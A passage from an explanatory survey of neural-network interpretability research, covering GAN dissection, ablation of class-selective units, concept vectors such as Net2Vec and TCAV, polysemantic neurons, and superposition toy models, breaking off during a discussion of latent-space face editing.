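GAN dissection inserts or removes an object by changing a weighted set of units, although it is one of the best-known results about individual units. An insertion changes the activations by α ⊙ (*k* − *r*). If the chosen units are near zero beforehand, this change is close to α ⊙ *k*, a fixed list of 512 numbers of which 20 are not zero. Adding this list moves the activations along a sparse direction, meaning one with weight on only a few units.

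Removal is less like moving along a direction. Setting 20 units to zero erases all the information in them, including 19 independent combinations of their values that may have nothing to do with the object, whereas removing a single direction would erase only one combination. In the earlier two-unit example, setting one unit to zero weakened "tree" but also disturbed the perpendicular direction. Setting 20 units to zero can disturb many more such directions.

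*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* gives a direct but imperfect comparison. It used a newer generator of church images that sometimes reproduced the watermarks of stock photographs. The table shows the number of visible watermarks in 1,000 images.

| Change to the generator | Middle of image | Bottom of image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
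| Weights changed along one direction | 0 | 0 |

Removing 60 units also began to distort the rest of the picture, whereas the single-direction edit changed little else. The edit replaces the layer's weights *W* with *W* + Λ*d*ᵀ, where *d* is a direction in the incoming activations and Λ is a list of changes to the layer's outputs. For incoming activations *a*, the output before any nonlinearity changes by Λ(*d*ᵀ*a*), so the edit has no effect at positions where *d*ᵀ*a* is zero. Bau and colleagues computed *d* from the watermarks in ten images, accounting for correlations between units. When they ignored those correlations and restricted *d* to single units, the same calculation yielded their ranking of watermark units.

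The two methods differ in more than the choice between units and directions, because the edit also had an optimised output, Λ. Bau and colleagues fitted Λ to an example in which removing units had already erased a watermark. A fairer test would remove only the reading along *d* and leave the weights unchanged. Still, the edit was more precise than the removal of 30 units that produced its example, which suggests that those units contained much besides the watermark.

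### What the segmentation network can miss

All the object measurements in GAN dissection depend on an imperfect segmentation network. It has no label for some of the patterns that units match. For example, one unit in the living room generator consistently produced white bars at the top and bottom of the image, and dissection could not label it. The network also detects only recognisable objects. If an intervention distorts a tree so much that the network no longer labels it as a tree, its pixels count as removed. Similarly, chair legs without the rest of the chair may not count as a chair.

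The segmentation network learned from photographs, so it makes further errors on unrealistic images. When Bau and colleagues dissected an older bedroom generator whose images were often distorted, they found units that seemed to match "sky", "ground" and "building". These labels disappeared when they discarded units whose most activating images had an FID of 55 or more. The same weakness could affect the search for causal units, because an optimiser that rewards pixels labelled "door" also rewards those labelled wrongly. The 2020 method avoids that risk when it chooses units, since it doesn't optimise the effect of an intervention, but it still relies on the segmentation network to measure the result.

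GAN dissection cannot remove or insert some objects because the generator rarely draws them. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, used the same segmentation network to compare 10,000 generated images with 10,000 photographs. People, cars and fences took up much less of the generated church pictures than of the real ones. When Bau and colleagues tried to recreate particular photographs, the generator often left these objects out instead of drawing them badly. Dissection can match a unit only to objects that appear in the output, so it has little chance of finding a car unit in a generator that leaves out cars.

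## Does a network depend on its concept-selective units?

Some image generators depend on small groups of concept units, since removing 20 units can erase most of the windows from their pictures. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind ran a similar test on classifiers, removing units and measuring how many more pictures the classifiers got wrong. They reported that units that respond mainly to one class matter no more than units with no obvious preference. A group based mainly at MIT replied within months that selective units do matter, but that averaging over all classes hides the damage.

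### The selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured each unit's preference for one class with an index adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*).

Here *a* is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and *b* is its average activation on all other classes. If a unit averages 3 on pictures of cats and 1 on everything else, its selectivity is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

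The index depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. A unit that averages 0.03 on cats and 0.01 on everything else also scores 0.5, although it may be too weak to affect the network's answer. A unit can also match a concept perfectly without preferring one class. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, has ten classes, six of which are animals. A unit with an activation of 1 for every animal and 0 for everything else has *a* = 1 and *b* = 5/9, so its selectivity is only 0.29. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured selectivity only for classes and that their results might not extend to other features.

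### Removing units one at a time

Morcos and colleagues tested a small fully connected network trained on MNIST handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's performance on test images dropped. They then compared this drop with the unit's selectivity using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

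In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and in the later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated. In the ResNet, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and Barrett (2018) summarized these results in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* by saying that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing ones.

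Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that generalise well depend less on individual units. They shuffled some or all of the training labels, which forces a network to memorise pictures because the labels no longer follow a pattern. As they removed units at random, these networks lost accuracy on their training pictures faster than networks trained on correct labels. They explain that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random deletion is more likely to remove something the network needs.

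The pattern also held without shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10 with 96 combinations of settings, and the networks that tolerated deletion better tended to be more accurate on new pictures (rank correlation 0.914). But the deleted units were chosen at random, and a network could tolerate many random deletions while still depending on a few concept units for a particular class.

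Batch normalisation had reduced the number of concept detectors in AlexNet. In the CIFAR-10 networks, it made units less selective and the networks more robust to having units deleted. Morcos and colleagues took this as a hint that highly selective units might even be harmful. The evidence is indirect, because batch normalisation changes much else about how a network trains.

### Damage to particular classes

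In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the test on AlexNet and ResNet18 networks, some trained on ImageNet and some on 365 kinds of scene, and confirmed the main result. In the AlexNet trained on scenes, removing any one unit lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, and removing more selective units tended to lower it less.

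However, Zhou and colleagues also measured accuracy on each class separately. When they removed a unit that responded to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

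These figures are compatible because overall accuracy is an average over 365 equally common classes. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 23/365, or about 0.06 points, and slight gains in other classes can offset that drop.

The largest accuracy drop among 365 classes exaggerates a unit's effect, since the network will always misclassify a few more pictures from some class by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed random directions for comparison, by rotating the layer's activations and setting one of the new axes to zero. The largest drops were smaller for random directions than for units, so chance doesn't explain the whole effect.

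A unit's selectivity helped predict how severe the damage to its worst-affected class would be, but was less useful for predicting which class that would be. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess the worst-affected class from a unit's selectivity for every class. On networks not used in its training, it identified the correct class for 38% of units, far better than a random guess among 365 classes.

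Removing several units did more damage. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Accuracy on that class fell by 28 points on average after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing random units made almost no difference.

### Removing units in groups

Removing one unit may do nothing if others carry the same information, as happened when researchers deleted the sentiment neuron from a classifier's input. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, therefore removed units cumulatively. They ranked units by how much their activity revealed about the class, or by an information-theoretic version of selectivity, and started from either the top or the bottom of the ranking. They used small fully connected networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and pictures of clothing,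 and averaged each result over 35 or 50 networks.

When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units in a network together, their results resembled those of Morcos and colleagues. Removing the least informative units could do more damage than removing units at random. But when they ranked each layer separately, removing the most informative or most selective units usually did the most damage.

They explain the reversal as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points, respectively. Two units in a later layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. The more selective unit matters more within each layer, but across the whole network the more selective units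 seem to matter less.

Real networks can behave like this because early units supply general features that later units depend on, while later units are more selective but also more redundant. In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, 100 units were enough for full accuracy, and the network lost its ability to classify pictures only after Amjad and colleagues had removed about 250.

Simpson's paradox can't fully explain the difference, though, because Morcos and colleagues had also analysed their convolutional networks layer by layer. They found a negative relationship in early layers and none in later ones, where Amjad and colleagues would predict a positive one. Batch normalisation may account for part of the difference, since Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained with it.

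Removing units in groups may account for another part. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, removed units cumulatively from a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, like the largest network that Morcos and colleagues had tested. In the last of its four blocks of layers, removing the most selective units first did more damage than removing units at random, but in the three earlier blocks it did less. Group removal therefore revealed a dependence on selective units near the output that single deletions had not shown. The positive relationship that Amjad and colleagues found in early layers did not appear in this network.

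### Recognising a ski resort with 20 units

In 2020, Bau and colleagues looked for the units that matter most to each class in VGG-16, the scene classifier in which they had found the airplane unit. They removed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, one at a time, and ranked them by how much each removal hurt recognition of a single class. They ranked the units on training pictures and tested the removal of groups on different pictures, so units that looked important by luck could not inflate the results.

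For ski resorts, the four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, and removing these four units lowered that to 64.0%. The table shows the results for larger groups of units.

| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance is 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
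| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty units were therefore nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts and, with the rest of the layer intact, close to necessary. Bau and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the test for all 365 classes. Removing each class's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

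The ski resort column gives balanced accuracy, as in the test of the airplane unit. If a picture counts as a ski resort when that is the network's top answer, the intact network rarely mislabels other scenes as ski resorts, so a score of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. Removing four units would reduce this to about 28%, and removing 20 to about 7%.

On this reading, lower accuracy on ski resorts explains only about 0.15 points of the 0.7-point fall in overall accuracy when 20 units were removed. Most of the fall must have come from other scenes, presumably ones that also contain snow or mountains. Bau and colleagues also found that the units important to the most classes were the ones that best matched a concept, which fits this explanation. A snow unit can thus be important to several classes without being very selective for any of them.

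However, Bau and colleagues chose these units because removing them did damage, so the sharp drops don't by themselves show that what a unit responds to indicates how important it is. A stronger test is to choose units by what they respond to before measuring the effect of removing them.

In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) used one set of pictures to find units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or written words in an AlexNet trained without labels. They then set each group of units to zero and measured the change in accuracy on each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The four groups affected different classes, and the average correlation between their patterns of accuracy change was only 0.02. The groups were large, though, and in one layer more than a third of the units were selective for one of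 the four categories.

Later work on sound shows that removing neurons can affect concepts other than the ones they respond to. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) tested this in an audio model. When they removed 22 neurons that responded to both angry and happy speech, the model's accuracy on both emotions fell. But when they removed 26 neurons that responded to both classical music and jazz, the main change they reported was better accuracy on country and pop.

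### Training networks to avoid selective units

All these experiments removed units from finished networks. Leavitt and Morcos wanted to know whether a network has to learn selective units in the first place. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, they added a term for the average selectivity of a network's units to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity.

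A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Neither applies to the output layer, whose units have to be selective because each one stands for a class.

Without a penalty on selectivity, a ResNet18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet reached 51.6% accuracy with an average selectivity of 0.35. A moderate penalty lowered selectivity to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lost only about two percentage points of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest reward they tried. At the largest reward for ResNet18, accuracy fell to about 25%.

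These networks learned to classify pictures well with few selective units, so high selectivity isn't necessary for good performance. But an ordinary network may still rely on the selective units it has learned, in which case removing them could harm its performance.

A network could also lower the penalty by spreading its selectivity over combinations of units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective directions they could find. Overall, these directions also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the networks had not simply moved their selectivity from single units to combinations. But in the last two convolutional layers, where object detectors are most common, the most selective directions stayed about as selective as before. Those layers may still have represented classes along directions that mix units.

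Ranadive and colleagues found that the penalty's effect depends on when it starts. In their ResNet, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images, then fell in all but the last block. A very strong penalty on the earlier blocks lowered final accuracy if it applied from the start, but had little effect if it began after the first pass or later. They suggest that many selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are left over from that early stage of training. A mild penalty did little harm even when applied from the start, which is consistent with Leavitt and Morcos's results.

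### Which results conflict

Morcos et al. and Zhou et al. agree on how removing one unit affects overall accuracy. By that measure, "cat neurons" are no more important than other units. That claim is misleading about individual classes, though, because a class can lose a large share of its accuracy when a single unit is removed. Leavitt and Morcos's results are compatible with both sets of findings because they concern what a network could have learned instead.

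Findings conflict on whether the more selective units within a layer matter more to overall accuracy. The answer seems to vary with the depth of the layer, whether the network uses batch normalisation, and how many units are removed together. Researchers would need to vary these factors one at a time in otherwise identical networks to separate their effects.

Researchers also disagree about whether single units are the right place to look. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding networks. That goes further than their experiments support, since a network that could have learned to work without selective units may still depend on the ones it has. They also propose a fairer test than that of Zhou and colleagues, who compared units only with random directions. Researchers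 would remove a unit that is selective for a feature such as curves and measure how much the network's performance on round objects drops. They would then remove a direction that represents curves by combining many units, and see whether performance drops more.

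## Why did researchers turn from single units to directions?

The test that Leavitt and Morcos proposed in 2020 treats a fitted combination of units as a serious alternative to the single unit, as many researchers already did. Some had found that a combination matches a concept better than any one unit does. Others had found directions more convenient, or kept finding units that responded to several unrelated things. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic and Harvard offered an explanation for such units that gave the field a theoretical reason to prefer directions.

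### One weight for every unit

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, made the most direct comparison. They used the labelled pictures of network dissection and its threshold, so each unit marks the positions where its activation is in its top 0.5%. But they started from a concept instead of a unit, and learned one weight for every unit in the layer. The predicted mask for picture *x* is

*M*(*x*) = σ(Σ *w*ₖ · 1[*A*ₖ(*x*) > *T*ₖ]).

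The bracket equals 1 where the activation *A* of unit *k* exceeds its threshold *T*, and 0 elsewhere. The function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A pixel counts as part of the concept if that value is above one half, which happens when the weights of the active units add up to more than zero.

Suppose that, for "dog", a snout unit has a weight of 2, a fur unit 1 and a sheep unit −2. A pixel where the snout and fur units are active has a sum of 3 and counts as dog. A pixel where the fur and sheep units are active has a sum of −1 and doesn't, although the fur unit alone would have counted it as dog.

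A single unit is a weighted combination of units in which every weight but one is zero. For each of 682 concepts, Fong and Vedaldi picked the best unit and trained the weights of a combination on one set of pictures, then scored both on another. They also trained classifiers on each unit's average activation to judge whether a picture contains a concept at all.

In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, combinations of units were better on average than the best single unit at both outlining and classifying concepts. They outlined colours up to four times as well. In the last convolutional layer, combinations at least matched the best unit for 75.7% of concepts in outlining and 88.1% in classification.

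A single unit did better than a weighted combination of units for about a quarter of the outlined concepts, but this is weak evidence for single units. A combination could always have matched the best unit by putting all its weight on that unit, so where it did worse, training had found a worse solution or overfitted. Fong and Vedaldi traced these cases mostly to concepts with only 10 to 100 training pictures and to objects that cover less than 1% of a picture. Since a combination can always match the best unit, it isn't surprising that combinations usually do better, and the size of the gain matters more than how often they do.

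The fourfold gain for colours is probably inflated, because a single unit's mask is too small to match a colour well, while 128 masks combined could cover up to 64% of positions. The classification test avoids this problem because it has no threshold, and combinations still did better than single units there.

### How many units a concept takes

Fong and Vedaldi then kept only the units with the largest weights and retrained. Outlining worked best with about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification levelled off by about 50 units for most kinds of concept, and by about 15 for scenes.

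These peaks only approximate the number of units the network uses. For parts and materials, performance fell when Fong and Vedaldi added more units, although a larger set can do anything a smaller one can. They attribute the fall to less stable training. The figure for colours also partly reflects the small masks. For objects, though, 16 units is close to the 20 that Bau and colleagues switched on and off in image generators.

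Combining units raised scores five- or sixfold in networks trained without human labels, compared with two- to fourfold in networks trained on labels. Bau and colleagues had found few object detectors in the networks trained without labels. Those networks evidently contained some of the missing information, but no single unit matched it well.

Searching through single units is still a good way to find the main contributors to a concept. For 82% of concepts in the last layer, units with a higher IoU tended to have larger positive weights. But the same unit often contributed to several concepts. One unit was active on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it may detect animal torsos in general.

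Researchers can also use the weights to compare concepts. The concept nearest to "dog" was "cat", with a cosine similarity of 0.81 (1 means the same direction). Subtracting "green" from "grass" and adding "blue" led to "sky", though with a similarity of only 0.17.

A direction that fits a concept better is not necessarily easier for people to understand. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study by Klindt and others that tested ease of understanding separately. On average, combinations of units responded to more coherent sets of pictures than single units did, both in convolutional networks and in brain recordings. This is compatible with the rotation test because that test used random directions.

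### More concepts than units

Fong and Vedaldi had reason to expect their result, because a layer usually has far fewer units than there are concepts in a complex scene. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units, while the image dataset used in network dissection covers 1,197 concepts. If the layer represents all of them, some concepts must share units.

The argument holds only if the network represents these concepts, and a network trained to classify objects may ignore most of them. The argument also doesn't show which concepts share units. A network could represent 200 concepts with one unit each and spread the rest over the remaining 56 units.

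A layer with 256 units has only 256 perpendicular directions, so moving to directions doesn't by itself solve the problem either. The network must let directions overlap or build some concepts out of others, for example by recognising a bedroom from a bed, a pillow and a lamp.

### Concept vectors from a user's own pictures

Directions also became popular because they are convenient. Network dissection is tied to a fixed list of concepts. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users define a concept by supplying examples. Their method, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), has four steps:

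1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as stripes, and random pictures as counterexamples.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept vector *v* has length 1, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept's side.
4. For each picture of a class, such as zebras, calculate how the score for that class would change if the activations moved slightly along *v*.

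The result of the last step is the sensitivity

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*.

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of activations, *h* is the network's score for the class, and ∇*h* lists how fast that score rises with each activation. Suppose a layer has two units and the "stripes" direction *v* is (0.8, 0.6). For one picture, the zebra score rises at a rate of 2 with the first activation and falls at a rate of 1 with the second. The sensitivity is then 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1, so moving the activations slightly in the "stripes" direction would raise the zebra score.

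The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity. It doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a concept that raises the zebra score very slightly in every picture gets the maximum TCAV score of 1.

With this method, researchers don't have to search for a unit that detects stripes. Thirty pictures of each concept from an image search were enough to show that arms mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. Kim and colleagues also found that the concept "female" influenced the class "apron". In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, a kind of aneurysm typical of a more severe grade had a high score for the mildest grade, which was consistent with the network's tendency to rate mild cases too severely.

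Kim and colleagues tested TCAV scores in a case where they could estimate the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures with written captions, some of which were wrong, then removed the captions to see whether each network relied on them. For both classes they report, the scores closely matched what the networks relied on.

This is good evidence that TCAV can identify what influences a network. But Kim and colleagues didn't compare their vectors with single units, so their results show that directions are useful but don't establish that the network stores each concept along one.

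Finding a vector for a concept does not show that the network represents that concept. TCAV gives each unit a separate weight at every position of its feature map, so a layer of 256 units with 13-by-13 maps has 43,264 weights. With that many weights, a linear boundary can split a few dozen pictures into almost any two sets.

Kim and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They accept a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test ruled out a misleadingly high score for "dotted" in pictures of zebras.

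### What else a concept vector can pick up

Repeating the training can't remove an unintended cue if it appears in the examples every time. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes. The vector presumably reflected the suits and ties in the pictures of executives, so if it influences the model's prediction of a class, the clothes could be the cause.

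The choice of counterexamples also matters. appliedAI TransferLab's *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, a review of the method, warns that a vector for "male" can easily turn into one for "human with suit" if the user chooses counterexamples carelessly. Kim and colleagues' partial remedy is to use related concepts as counterexamples. For example, a vector that separates stripes from dots and meshes can't rely only on the presence of a pattern.

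Picking the best of 256 single units leaves much less room to overfit the examples than setting the thousands of weights in a direction. Researchers could still mislabel a unit that responds to pinstripes as "CEO" if the CEOs in the example pictures wear them.

A single vector can also hide variety within a concept. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) fitted a separate vector for each picture, in six vision networks. The vectors for cars formed groups, such as near and distant cars, and some overlapped with the vectors for buses and trucks. The vectors also depended on the background, because each one separates an object from its surroundings. A single vector for cars therefore summarizes many slightly different directions, and training it on as few as 50 to 100 pictures averages out the smaller groups.

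### Cat faces and car fronts

All the methods so far start with a concept. Researchers who started with units had a different problem, because many units have no single meaning. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces this idea in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on "multifaceted" neurons. *Feature Visualization* helped popularise it a year later by showing a unit that responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies. It concluded that neurons might not be the right units of meaning.

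In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) called units that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. One unit in InceptionV1, the ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To test whether a shared shape or texture explained this, they generated images that activate the unit strongly. The images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common property.

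Polysemantic units are a particular problem when tracing how a network computes its answer. Olah and colleagues wanted to explain networks as circuits, meaning groups of features and the weights that connect them. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

One circuit suggested why such units form. A unit in a middle layer detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a separate car unit. The network had therefore separated cars from dogs before it mixed them. Olah and colleagues suggested that this saves units for other tasks. It does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, because later layers can still distinguish them.

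*Zoom In* proposed that the basic elements of a network are features, and that features correspond to directions, but most of its evidence came from single units. After thousands of hours of inspection, the researchers believed most units were understandable.

The researchers' best example was a family of units that detect curves at different angles. These units responded as expected to real and artificial curves, and the next layer used them to detect circles and spirals. The researchers could also set weights by hand to make units that behaved much like the originals. They thus still treated the single unit as the common case, and turned to directions to include the exceptions.

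### The Spider-Man neuron

The best later evidence for concept neurons in vision comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match pictures with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described a unit that responds to photographs and drawings of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, and to the written word "spider". It resembles the human neuron that responded to Halle Berry. By contrast, a face unit in the older InceptionV1 barely responds to drawings of faces.

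Goh and colleagues at OpenAI report that most units in this version of CLIP were easy to interpret. They judged this from generated images and from the pictures that activated each unit, a method that can make a unit seem easier to interpret than it is. They also noticed that some units behave differently at medium and strong activation.

There is some evidence that these units affect CLIP's answers. One unit responds both to piggy banks and to the text "$$$". Researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by adding text to the picture to make this unit fire. However, the added text also changes many other units, so this isolates the unit's effect less well than setting its activation directly.

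CLIP could often recognise photographs of San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco unit. They also couldn't break this recognition down into units for things like "California" and "city". They suspected that the model represents San Francisco as a direction or as some more complicated structure.

The Spider-Man unit also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a unit is polysemantic. To someone who didn't know the character, the unit would seem to respond to an unrelated mix of an animal, a man in a red costume and a word. The cat and car unit may also have a theme that nobody has recognised, although the generated images make that less likely.

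### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how a network could store more features than it has units. Their model compresses a list of features *x* into a smaller layer, *h* = *Wx*, and then tries to recover the list:

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and *b* is a list of constants. Each column of *W* is the direction that stores one feature. The features are sparse, meaning that each is usually zero.

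Suppose the layer has two units and must store three features. Each feature can have a direction of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the layer's state is (1, 0). Projecting this state onto the three directions gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference, and with *b* set to zero, ReLU removes them. The table shows other cases.

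| Active features | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Second | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The layer recovers a feature perfectly when it occurs alone, recovers two at half strength when they occur together, and loses all three when they occur at once. Superposition therefore works well only if features are rare. If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, two or more coincide in only about 1% of the cases where any is active, compared with 57% if each is active half the time.

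No search through the two units would find these features, because neither unit isolates one of them. Unit 1 responds to all three, positively to one and negatively to the others. Unit 2 has the same value, 0.87, when the second feature is present alone and when the first and second are present together.

The nonlinearity is essential. For equally important features, the loss of a purely linear model is roughly

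Σᵢ (1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²,

where the first sum is the cost of leaving features out and the second is the cost of interference. Three directions at 120 degrees cost 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, while storing two features at right angles and dropping the third costs only 1. A linear model therefore gains nothing from the extra feature. With ReLU, negative interference costs nothing when one feature is active, so storing all three becomes worthwhile.

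Elhage and colleagues found that trained models can store more features than they have dimensions when the features are often zero. With five features and two dimensions, a model kept only the two most important features when all were usually active. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the model stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

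In larger models, the less important features went into superposition first, while the most important ones kept their own directions. This might help explain why real networks have some units that respond to a single feature alongside polysemantic ones. According to Elhage and colleagues, a privileged basis encourages features to line up with units, while superposition pushes them away.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer grows exponentially with the number of units. A layer can therefore represent more features than it has units, provided that the features are sparse enough.

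If superposition lets a layer hold thousands of overlapping features, researchers can't list them all in advance and train a vector for each. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), the superposition hypothesis led researchers to develop sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of features from the activations without labels. The paper cautions that treating features as directions is at best a useful approximation.

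The toy models show that superposition can happen, but the researchers designed the models' features to be sparse and independent. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results apply to real networks. Their working definition of a feature is also still based on single neurons: a feature is a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. On this view, a polysemantic network is a compressed version of a larger network in which each neuron represents one feature.

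### Polysemantic units without superposition

A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. In the earlier example of a rotated layer, both values responded to trees and dogs, although the layer stored only two concepts, along perpendicular directions.

Units can also become polysemantic by chance, even in models with enough units for every feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that the random starting weights can place several features on the same unit, and that noise or a training penalty favouring sparse activity can keep them there. If 100 features each settled at random on one of 1,000 units, about five pairs would share a unit on average. Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

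In language models, some units may appear to mix concepts only because one word has several meanings. A unit that is active for river banks and savings banks may simply respond to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that such shared word forms distort measures of polysemanticity.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* requires evidence that the directions overlap and that the features can still be recovered from them. Recovering more features than the layer has units would establish the stronger claim that the layer has too few units to give each feature its own. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues went beyond labeling units by tracing the car signal from a clean car unit into the dog units. But they didn't count the features in the dog units' layer, so the network may have mixed cars with dogs even though it had enough units to keep them separate.

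## Do units or directions give better control of generated images?

The arguments for directions over single units have so far relied mainly on classifiers and toy models. Image generators allow a more practical test, which is whether an edit makes the intended change without altering the rest of the picture.

Work on directions in image generators predates GAN dissection. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained GANs on photographs of bedrooms and faces. Each generated picture came from a latent vector of 100 random numbers, and they found that they could combine visual concepts by adding and subtracting these vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for a woman with a neutral face from the vector for a smiling woman, then adding the vector for a man with a neutral face, should give a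 smiling man. The results were unstable with vectors from single pictures but consistent when the vectors from three pictures were averaged for each concept.

In the same paper, Radford, Metz and Chintala also removed objects by switching off units. They drew boxes around 52 windows in 150 generated bedrooms and trained a logistic regression to predict from a layer's activations whether a position was on a window. They then switched off all 200 units with positive weights, everywhere in the picture. The generator mostly stopped drawing windows and put other objects in their place. Both kinds of control therefore date from 2015.

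### Directions from labelled pictures

A direction based on three pictures also picks up whatever else those pictures happen to share. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, used far more examples. Their method, InterFaceGAN, started with 500,000 faces from a Progressive GAN, which a separate classifier scored for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and trained a linear classifier on most of the corresponding latent vectors. As in TCAV, this gives a concept vector *n* of length 1, here for the generator's input, and the edit is

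*z*′ = *z* + α*n*.

The component along *n* rises by exactly α, so a positive α for "age" makes the face older and a negative α makes it younger.

The boundaries correctly classified 95.6% to 100% of held-out faces, but those faces also had extreme scores. On nearly all the generated faces, accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose. Part of the drop must come from ambiguous faces, such as middle-aged ones, which the scoring classifier may mislabel too.

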